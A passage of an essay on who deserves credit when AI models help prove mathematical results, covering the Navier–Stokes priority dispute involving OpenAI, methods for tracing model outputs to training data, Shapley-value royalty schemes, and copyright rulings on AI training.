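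Buckmaster says OpenAI then made two proposals. Under one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship", and that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster declined both proposals.

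TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's account. He says they discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof, and that he said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to author OpenAI's work, but denies ever asking to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he withdrew it during the call. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had acted with integrity and generosity.

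Nobody has independently checked either account, but they may conflict less than they seem to. Buckmaster mentions the authorship demand right after describing the proposed Navier–Stokes paper, the one paper Bubeck says he didn't want Alpöge to sign. If both men mean that paper, they mostly disagree about whether the request was fair. OpenAI had some reason not to want a competitor's employee on a paper about its unreleased model. But it was also offering one of two collaborators a famous paper without the other, while their own papers were still unfinished.

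The pair released their results just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had wanted. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". About 12 hours later, OpenAI published its proof, acknowledging that the pair had been first on forced Euler but claiming the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

### Whether OpenAI worked independently

Altman has confirmed that OpenAI began work because of the rumours. The parties disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which approach to take, and whether the pair's unpublished drafts helped train its model.

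Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard the word "forced". He knew of almost nobody else working on the problem that way, and he doubted that a model would choose that approach within days if given only the problem statement. Scientific American reports that he alleges OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing about the pair's work.

OpenAI's answer is fairly good. The official problem includes versions C and D, and the company says it gave those to some groups of agents and A and B to others, so it didn't need a tip to try them. Its agents had also solved Euler without a force, which one wouldn't expect from a team copying the pair. But staff steered the agents during the work, and one would need the logs to tell whether staff favoured forcing before they had any mathematical reason to.

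The two groups' papers describe different mechanisms. In the Boussinesq paper, the blowup comes from infinitely many layers, each growing on the instability that earlier layers created. In OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, it comes from a single vortex that shrinks and spins faster and faster. Small pulses around the vortex carry momentum in a way that cancels the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have copied the pair's proof. Still, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method was similar to the pair's, and Quanta Magazine says both groups relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

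That makes it hard to excuse OpenAI for naming neither of them in its account of earlier work. The account discusses Leray's 1934 work and even an earlier paper by Buckmaster on a different question. Even if the agents rediscovered the idea of building a blowup with a force, the company should have cited the people who had been publishing on it for years.

It is harder to tell whether the drafts contributed to OpenAI's model. Alpöge and Buckmaster say in *Blowup for the Boussinesq equations with smooth forcing* that they generally put all their intermediate write-ups into Codex. When Buckmaster asked OpenAI about this, it told him that the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. OpenAI said in its announcement that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was released. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified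 data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

A day later the company went further, telling the *New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" could have affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement. That period covers the breakthrough of 15 August and everything after it, so if the statement is true, the model didn't learn the Euler proof from Buckmaster's prompts. The statement doesn't cover most of the year in which the pair worked on simpler equations, and it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. Drafts from that earlier period would have been less useful, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic strategy.

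On the public evidence, OpenAI probably knew that somebody had made a breakthrough but found its proof without using the pair's mathematics. Mathematicians have never treated acting on that kind of knowledge as theft, because nobody owns an open problem. They have always worked harder on hearing that a rival was close, but in the past they couldn't catch up in four days.

### What each claimant would get

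Under the traditional norm, the credit would divide roughly as follows.

| Claimant | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Citations and credit for the strategy, and perhaps a prize for it, but not the theorem |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Discovery credit for the forced Boussinesq and Euler results, and for unforced Navier–Stokes |
| OpenAI's team | Discovery credit for forced Navier–Stokes and unforced Euler, with responsibility for errors and missing citations |
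| The model | A description in the paper |
| Authors in the training data | A citation if the proof uses an identifiable idea of theirs, otherwise nothing |

The originators get the least credit relative to what people in the field think they deserve. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa should get a Fields Medal. Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote in their paper that "the primary intellectual credit for the underlying strategy belongs to" the originators. Hamilton was in the same position after Perelman's proof, but he'd had about twenty years to become known for his method before anyone finished it.

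Their claim doesn't extend to everything that followed. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the unforced Navier–Stokes proof of 20 November followed one of the routes that experts expected. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The people who developed those numerical methods have the better claim to be its predecessors.

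OpenAI's team has an unusual claim, because Bubeck says it had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. He said this to show that the team hadn't steered the model towards the pair's ideas. It also means that if OpenAI's staff deserve credit, it is for building and running the system. This doesn't affect priority, which depends only on who made the result public first. Custom is less consistent about how to credit the model. When Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November, Tao still referred to him as its human author.

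### The cost of waiting

Alpöge and Buckmaster could have released their Lean files on 22 August, ten days before OpenAI started. Nobody could then have questioned their priority on forced Euler, and OpenAI would have had to build on their work openly. They waited because they wanted readers to see a proper argument first, but they get no credit for that under the priority rule.

Many mathematicians think the argument is what matters. In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a certified answer isn't yet a solution, because a solution also needs a proof that people can understand and use. On their view, OpenAI had found the answer first, but the problem might still be unsolved. This standard would be fairer to people who take time over their write-ups, but it would make priority much harder to judge, because experts can argue for years about whether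 they understand a proof, whereas Lean either accepts it or doesn't.

On 3 September, before the dispute became public, Tao (2026) said he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. A famous open problem draws people into developing new ideas, and fewer will do so once a machine has produced an answer. After the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

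The usual defence of the rule, that it spreads researchers across different approaches, is weaker here too, because a company with 10,000 agents can try them all itself. The rule also discourages people from spending a year on a problem if a company can overtake them after hearing only a rumour of success.

### Two groups and one model

In the unclonable encryption case, no company was racing its customers, and everyone behaved well. Unclonable encryption uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that a thief can't split the ciphertext into two versions that both reveal the message once the key is known. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019. Existing schemes either were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions.

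Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at a talk in Berkeley. Each gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI model. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes their different methods. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress, and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used a system built at UCLA that has models propose solutions and criticise them.

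Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 one morning, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. A student of Ananth's who was friends with Ragavan noticed the overlap before either paper was public and put the three researchers in touch. They have discussed merging the papers.

Under a strict priority rule, Ananth and Sahai get the credit because they were first by an afternoon. That seems a poor way to assign credit, because the gap is almost no evidence of anyone's ability. As Ananth said of the model, "Everybody has access to it." Suppose 30 people at a talk ask a model the question that week, and it succeeds one time in three. About ten of them will have a proof, and the one credited as first will probably be whoever typed the question first.

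Neither group had seen the other's work, so neither plagiarized the other. But they weren't independent sources of the idea, as two mathematicians who each thought of the same construction would be, because the same model came up with it both times. Each group's own contribution was choosing the question, guiding the model, and checking and explaining the answer. Those contributions differed, so a merged paper could honestly credit both groups.

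The paper would also need to credit Broadbent. Just before posting it, Ananth realised that he had seen the model's first construction before. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year. The new work proved that the scheme was more secure than they had shown. Broadbent said it felt as if researchers had given the model the result "on a silver platter".

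Independence is easier to recognise when people use different methods. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed to a "completely independent" result on Euler blowup by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar. Their method was different enough that nobody would suspect them of borrowing from Alpöge and Buckmaster. They had used a neural network to find a promising candidate for a blowup, though they hadn't yet proved that it was stable. They used language models mainly for side tasks such as searching the literature.

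A shared model might also carry ideas from one user to another if it is still in training and its maker trains it on what users type. A finished model doesn't carry recent ideas between users if it can't search other people's conversations. OpenAI was still training the model it used on Navier–Stokes while the agents were working, so Buckmaster had more reason to ask whether ideas had passed between users than Ragavan would have had.

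### Possible remedies

Dated deposits would let researchers prove what they had before they were ready to publish. Robert Hooke did this in 1676 when he published his law of springs as an anagram, revealing the answer two years later. Today a researcher could post a hash, a short code calculated from her Lean file. Nobody can recover the proof from the hash, but once she releases the file, anyone can check that the two match. The deposit shouldn't name the problem, or it would start the rumour she is worried about. It should also expire after perhaps six months, because otherwise people could claim results indefinitely without sharing them.

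A deposit would have made little difference to the Navier–Stokes dispute, where OpenAI accepted the pair's dates for Euler. A deposit can show who had a result first, but not whether the second group worked independently.

Joint release suits cases like Ragavan's, where the results are the same and the groups trust each other. It worked badly for Navier–Stokes because the results differed and the faster group set the timetable. Buckmaster wanted weeks to improve the papers, while OpenAI already had a verified proof of a bigger result. A journal editor or mathematical society could hold both papers and agree on a release date, which would at least keep authorship out of the negotiation. But a company that expects other labs to catch up within days may not agree to wait.

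Disclosing prompts and start dates would help more in judging independence. Alpöge and Buckmaster give the dates of their main results, name the models they used, and say what they put into them. OpenAI published its start date, admitted to the rumour, and says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, but it hasn't published the agents' logs. An outside mathematician could search the 4.9 million messages in those logs for the first mention of forcing, or of Córdoba, and see who introduced it. The logs wouldn't show what the model had learned in training.

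The most useful remedy for that is to limit training on unpublished drafts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A mathematician who pays for her own subscription may not know which rule applies to her. De-identification doesn't protect her much either, because a lemma is just as useful to a rival without her name on it.

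Andreas Thom's complaint about the non-sofic group shows that the problem isn't limited to Buckmaster. According to Notebookcheck, Thom argues that OpenAI's one-line denial covered only whether its system could look up his conversations, not whether it had trained on them.

AI companies could exclude researchers' drafts from training unless the researchers opt in. They would lose some valuable training data, and their models might become slightly worse at mathematics. A narrower rule would apply only when a company uses its own model to compete on an open problem, and would require the company to let an outside auditor check whether the training data included users' unpublished work on that problem. OpenAI's confidence about the last two months suggests that it keeps records good enough for such a check. Until companies accept something like this, a researcher would be wise to read the data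 terms before typing in an unpublished idea.

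## Whether each source's share can be traced and measured

An auditor who found a mathematician's unpublished draft in a company's training data still couldn't tell whether the draft had contributed to a particular proof. Asking the model wouldn't settle it either. A model can write a plausible account of where an idea came from, but training leaves it no record to consult.

During training, a program shows the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Each passage changes a great many parameters by a tiny amount, and later passages change the same ones again, so no parameter belongs to any one document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion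 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 140 tokens for each of its roughly 32 billion parameters.

People who ask for the source of a passage may want to know which documents resemble it, which documents caused the model to write it, or who first had the idea. Suppose a lemma appeared in a paper in 1975, a textbook restated it in 1990, and a student paraphrased the textbook in lecture notes. The model's wording might be closest to the notes even though the model learned the lemma mainly from the textbook, while the citation belongs to the 1975 paper. When Stephen Miller asked whether Astra had trained on his uncited 2016 paper, he was asking about cause, but his claim to a citation depended only on having published the idea first.

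### Matching the wording

OLMoTrace is a free tool that looks for training documents containing the same words as an output. Its developers sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, rather like the entries in a dictionary, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole collection. For each answer, the tool does the following:

1. It finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data.
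2. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, about 23 for a typical answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by the keywords they share with the prompt and the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer. An expert rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. The developers then adjusted the tool using ratings from GPT-4o, which was slightly stricter than the expert. GPT-4o gave the final version's top document an average of 1.82 and its top five 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the right topic, but they don't show that the answer came from it.

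Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output, or that it would be the right thing to cite. In one of their examples, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits, which Tolkien invented. If a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool shows ten of them at random, so the original may not be among them.

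The tool also fails on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a rival tool on a measure of how high it ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share. Mathematicians change notation just as freely, so the tool could easily miss a borrowed lemma for the same reason.

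The search needs the complete training data, which the companies with the strongest models don't publish, though they could run the search themselves. OpenAI could check whether Miller's paper was in Astra's training data, but finding it there wouldn't prove that Astra had used it. Outsiders can only test whether a model behaves as if it had seen a particular document. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves creators to find out that their work was used, prove it, and go to court.

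### Estimating which documents caused an output

The direct way to test for cause is to remove a document, train the model again, and see whether the output becomes less likely. Nobody can do that for three billion documents. Training data attribution tries to estimate the answer from the model that already exists, and the best-known methods use influence functions. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The usual formula is

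$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training passage, $z'$ is the output, and $L$ is the model's error in predicting either one. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how much the error on $z$ would change with a small change to each parameter. The score is high when the small parameter changes that help the model predict the training passage also help it predict the output. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average error over all the training data changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would worsen the model's predictions across the training data.

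For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would be a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop before that. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied an approximation to large language models and observed that high scores tended to reflect surface features of the text more than its meaning.

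Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether influence scores identify the passages a model learned from. They trained one model on a large collection of text, and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. They then counted how many of the ten passages with the highest influence scores came from those sentences.

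The results varied widely. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was only 30%, while a simple keyword search got every one right. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, influence functions reached at most 35% with one collection and 26% with Wikipedia, though keyword search did worse.

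Most of the other passages had some connection with the answer. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top passages for a fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also got high scores, partly because of how the researchers scaled the scores, so a royalty system that relied on them might pay people for writing datelines.

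A fact that a model has learned may not trace back to any single document. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of any of those facts, along with some that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model on the rest. It still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the model could have guessed other answers from related facts. If a model can learn something from many sources, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, and it's unclear which one should get the credit.

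These models were small, and even the method that did best overall relied on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one to rank passages. Someone tracing the source of a new proof couldn't make that comparison. Larger models haven't given much better results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search beats these gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

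A stricter test is whether a method can predict how a model's error changes when researchers remove training data. They train many models on different parts of the data and compare the actual changes in error with the predicted ones. They report a correlation, where 1 means that the method ranked the changes perfectly and 0 means that it did no better than chance. *STRIDE* (2026) ran this test on models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the training data. An older method called RDS scored about 0.07 at every size and took 24 hours. STRIDE's method scored highest of the methods compared and took 9.9 hours on the largest model.

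That is real progress, and it suggests that estimating influence may keep taking less computing. Checking the estimates still takes a lot, because it requires retraining models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, checking took about 5,700 GPU hours. Someone tracing a proof by a model like Astra would have no practical way to check the answer.

Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report whichever supports their claim. In a dispute about credit, a company and the creator of an earlier work could each support their side with a credible-looking score.

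### Retrieval and searching afterwards

Some systems search a collection of documents before answering, give the model the passages they find, and link to them in the answer. This method, called retrieval, needs only a searchable collection, and it records which passages the model received, which training does not. But the model may cite a passage it didn't use, or rely on something it learned earlier and cite nothing.

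Readers can at least check the citations. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those rates are probably out of date, since today's systems are much stronger. Even a correct citation shows only that a document supports a statement, not that the document's author thought of it first.

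Models also differ from people in which statements they think need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) used sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". Llama 70B and DeepSeek selected these sentences for citation at a rate more than 25% higher than human judges did, perhaps because the label appears often in their training data.

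Someone usually has to search the literature after the output exists to find who had an idea first. Miller found his omitted paper with one web search. Such a search needs no access to the model or its training data, and it works whether the model borrowed the idea or rediscovered it. It is also the only one of these methods that addresses who had the idea first, which is what an academic citation is supposed to show.

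Other sources are harder to trace. In Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, models with a search engine often failed to find the published paper that a disguised proposal was based on. A search can fail because two fields use different words for the same idea, or because the idea appeared only in a conversation or an unpublished draft. If a mathematician has searched properly and still can't attribute a step, the Leiden Declaration tells her to say so.

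### What goes wrong when models choose the citations

An author who asks a model to do this search may get references to works that don't exist. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Two years later, authors at Agents4Science still complained about invented references. Better models with access to search should invent fewer, because they can check that a paper exists before citing it.

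Checking that cited papers exist doesn't help earlier researchers whose work the model never cites. Algaba and colleagues asked models to suggest references for machine-learning papers from memory. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that the models strongly favoured highly cited work and prestigious venues, and also favoured more recent papers and shorter titles. People do much of this too, but the models did it more, which strengthens the Matthew effect.

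Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found a similar preference with a different test. They hid citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology, asked six models to write replacements, and compared more than 63,000 passages with the originals. The models cited popular papers more often than the human authors had. The gap was larger where the human authors contrasted their own work with someone else's, because they tended to cite recent, specialised papers there. The models were also less critical of the work they cited.

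Algaba and colleagues found a preference for newer papers, while Liu, Chen and colleagues found one for older papers. Their tasks and models differed, so it's hard to say which finding is more general. The two studies agree about popularity, which matters more to an obscure predecessor.

People often cite colleagues they know, especially to support a claim, but the models in the 2026 study cited authors who were further away in the network of people who write papers together. *Who Gets Cited?* also reports that biases by gender and country are weaker in models' references than in human ones. A model might therefore be more likely than a human author to cite well-known researchers outside the author's circle, but less likely to cite little-known ones.

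### Dividing a result with the Shapley value

Suppose someone could trace every source correctly. She would still need a rule for dividing the credit or money between them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time, and record how much each adds when she joins. Her Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order:

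$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $P_i$ is the group that joined before contributor $i$, and $v$ is what a group can achieve together.

Say a result is worth 12 and needs a combiner M and two sources, A and B. Nobody can produce anything until all three have joined, so whoever joins last adds the full 12. There are six possible orders, and each contributor comes last in two of them. Averaging over the six orders gives each contributor $12\times 2/6=4$.

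The shares change if a fourth person, B2, can replace B. B2 might have written a textbook that restates B's lemma. The four can join in 24 possible orders, and B completes the result only if M and A have already joined and B2 hasn't. That happens in two orders (M, A, B, B2 and A, M, B, B2), so B gets $12\times 2/24=1$. B2 gets 1 for the same reason, and M and A get 5 each. The shares change further as more people can supply the lemma.

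| People who can supply B's idea | M | A | Each person with B's idea | All of them together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

So when many people have repeated an idea, each of them gets a very small share, even though the result is impossible without the idea. Their combined share is also small, since M and A can easily get the idea from someone else. This makes some sense as a market price, but it is a poor measure of B's achievement if the idea is common only because B published it and everyone found it useful.

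The formula doesn't reward B for being first, either. If B2 copied the lemma from B's paper, each still gets 1, because the calculation uses what each could contribute and ignores the dates. Academic custom would give B the citation and B2 nothing. Leaving B2 out of the calculation could fix this, but then somebody has to investigate who had the idea first, which is harder than applying the formula.

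The combiner's share also depends on competition. Suppose nobody can replace B, but a second person, M2, could have asked the same model the same question. M and M2 then get 1 each, while A and B get 5 each. As combining ideas becomes easier, the formula moves credit from the users to the sources, which people like Kun and Thom might reasonably welcome. But it would also reduce a human combiner's share if a rival was equally capable, and credit under the priority rule has never depended on how many other people could have found a theorem.

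Removing one contributor at a time would give an even odder answer. Without B, the group can use B2, so B seems to contribute nothing, and the same is true of B2. Influence functions estimate the effect of such removals, so they can miss the importance of a lemma that appears in a hundred textbooks.

### A proposal for royalties

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using the Shapley value to pay people whose copyrighted work trains a model. They chose it because it divides the whole amount, treats equal contributors equally, and gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing. It is the only rule that does all this and also adds up consistently across combined results.

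They measure what a group of owners $S$ contributes to an output $x$ by how much more likely their data makes it:

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\varnothing(x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a model trained with the group's data would produce $x$, and the denominator is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's share is her Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero.

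The researchers tried this with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They trained versions of an image generator on different combinations of the four painters' work. For a picture in one painter's style, that painter got the largest share. When a picture blended several styles, the painters involved got shares. Logos from four brands gave similar results. The researchers also tested a language model with 410 million parameters on five collections of text. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, while proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them not in English, had a negative value.

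These results are what one would hope for, but the painting test is weaker than it looks because it used a version of Stable Diffusion, which had almost certainly already been trained on works by all four painters. A version trained "without" Van Gogh had probably still learned a good deal about his work from that earlier training. The tests also used sources that anyone could tell apart by eye, whereas the hard cases in mathematics involve ideas that look alike across many documents.

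When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which belonged to none of the four brands, the shares came out nearly equal. They considered this sensible because it favoured no one. But the method divides each owner's value by the total even when the total is tiny, so a fixed royalty pool would pay four companies for a logo that drew on almost none of their work. The researchers acknowledge that using these ratios needs a better justification.

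The computation required rises very quickly with the number of owners, because an exact calculation needs a model for every possible combination of them. Four owners require 16 models, 20 require more than a million, and 30 require more than a billion. The researchers therefore recommend the method for a handful of large owners. Sampling some of the combinations, or estimating the values during a single training run, reduces the computation but introduces errors. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* describes methods that measure cause as "prohibitively expensive" for large language models.

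Owners could also manipulate the split by registering copies of their work. Suppose two illustrators' pictures are interchangeable, and either illustrator's pictures alone would be enough for an output worth 12. Each illustrator gets 6. If one of them registers copies of her pictures under another name, there appear to be three owners, each gets 4, and she collects 8. Copying would backfire for B in the earlier example, since two copies of B would together get only 2 instead of 4. Wang and colleagues leave the problem of copying to future work.

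They did consider the share due to the company that builds the model. If the company is treated as indispensable, the formula gives it a much larger share than any of the artists. That may be fair, but artists who hope a formula will protect them from the developer's bargaining power may be disappointed.

### Schemes that have tried to pay

No company appears to have paid creators by Shapley value, but some have paid, or promised to pay, according to a simpler measure of contribution.

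Tess.Design, an image marketplace that opened in May 2024, avoided having to measure each artist's share of an image. Each artist supplied pictures for a separate version of an image generator and got half the revenue when subscribers used that version. Every image therefore had one known artist, although the underlying generator had learned from many others who got nothing.

Tess closed in January 2026. Kapwing, the company behind it, reported in *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* that Tess took in $12,172 over 20 months and paid artists $18,000 in advances. No artist earned royalties beyond the advance. Half the revenue would have been about $6,100, or roughly $165 for each of the 37 artists if split equally. Kapwing had emailed 325 artists, and 6.5% agreed to take part. Many of the others objected to AI on principle or worried that it would cheapen their style,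 so a more accurate formula wouldn't have persuaded them.

ProRata, a start-up that runs a search engine called Gist, shares revenue with news publishers. It compares each statement in an answer with the publishers' articles, then assigns each source a percentage, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The percentage depends partly on who reported the information first. Combining resemblance with priority suits news better than the Shapley value does, because newspapers constantly repeat each other's stories. Digiday reports that ProRata has 500 publishers and gives them half of its revenue, divided according to how often their content contributes to answers. But the first source in ProRata's collection to report something may not have been the first anywhere, and the calculation leaves out people whose publishers haven't joined.

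Music is a harder case. A streaming service can identify each song it plays, but a generated song may draw on thousands, as *Computational Copyright* (2023) explains. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for musicians, licensed a start-up called Songfox to generate music. Euronews (2025) reported that Songfox would use technology from another company, Sureel, to trace each output to existing songs so that their creators could be paid. The Canadian society SOCAN announced in July 2026 that it would explore something similar with Musical AI (SOCAN, 2026).

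Bria, which sells image generation trained on licensed pictures, says it pays contributors according to the measured influence of their work. It says a work with a unique influence earns more, while contributors share the revenue from common concepts. This resembles the lesson of B and B2. The payment scheme may make commercial sense, but it would disadvantage an illustrator whose style became common because others imitated her.

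The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for music needs only to be good enough for its purpose. Existing royalty systems already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules, and musicians accept some inaccuracy because the alternative is often no payment. The argument is reasonable for dividing a pool of money among thousands of songs, since errors may partly cancel out over many outputs. It is less help to a mathematician who wants to know whether one lemma in a proof came from her paper, because errors can't cancel out over a single proof.

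Errors also won't cancel out if someone has a reason to push them in one direction. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found, using a very small model, that a developer could lower authors' measured shares while the model kept writing in their style. A royalty agreement would therefore need to cover how the developer may change the model, even if an independent company does the measuring.

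## What copyright gives the people whose work was used

Most people whose writing or pictures helped to train a model have no royalty agreement with its maker, so any legal claim they have is usually through copyright. A mathematician whose theorem or method was reused tends to get nothing, because copyright protects only her wording. Kun and Thom, for example, would have had no copyright claim over the non-sofic group even if OpenAI had never mentioned them.

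A writer may have a claim if a company copied her text to train its model, if the model reproduces her text for users, or if somebody has removed her name from it. Courts in several countries have ruled on such claims, and creators have lost more often than they have won.

### Copying a work to train a model

A company has to copy a work before it can train a model on it. In the United States, this copying infringes copyright unless it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), technology companies argue that training is transformative in this sense, and copyright owners answer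 that the models turn out material that competes with the originals.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to a flood of competing books. He also let Anthropic scan printed books it had bought. But he held that it was not fair use for the company to download more than seven million copies from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

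US law lets a judge or jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringed. Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 books in the case. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. AP (2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

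In the settlement, Anthropic was paying for piracy. An author whose book it bought, scanned and used for training in the same way gets no share, and neither does an author whose book it pirated if nobody had registered the copyright in time. Every eligible book earns the same $3,000, however much or little Claude learned from it, so nobody had to measure each author's influence.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mostly because he thought the authors had made the wrong arguments. He suggested a better one, now known as market dilution. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 copies a year, and machine-written romances reduce that to 6,000 without copying a sentence of hers. Chhabria thought such a loss could count under the fourth factor and would often defeat a fair use defence. He rejected Alsup's comparison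 with schoolchildren, because no child can turn out countless competing books with hardly any effort.

Developers reply that the machine-written romances are lawful. Copyright has never protected a novelist from rivals who borrow only her ideas, so counting those lost sales seems to protect ideas indirectly. The novelist can answer that the company copied her wording when it trained the model, and that the fourth fair use factor is the effect of such copying on the market for her books.

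I would not expect the theory to be easy to prove even if courts accept it.

 

The novelist would have to show that machine-written books caused the fall in sales, and the company would argue that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright romances would have done the same damage. Law360's *IP Notebook* still describes the theory as unsettled. The fourth factor is about sales, so the theory would do little for mathematicians, who don't live by selling their papers and stand to lose recognition instead.

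### The Ross appeal

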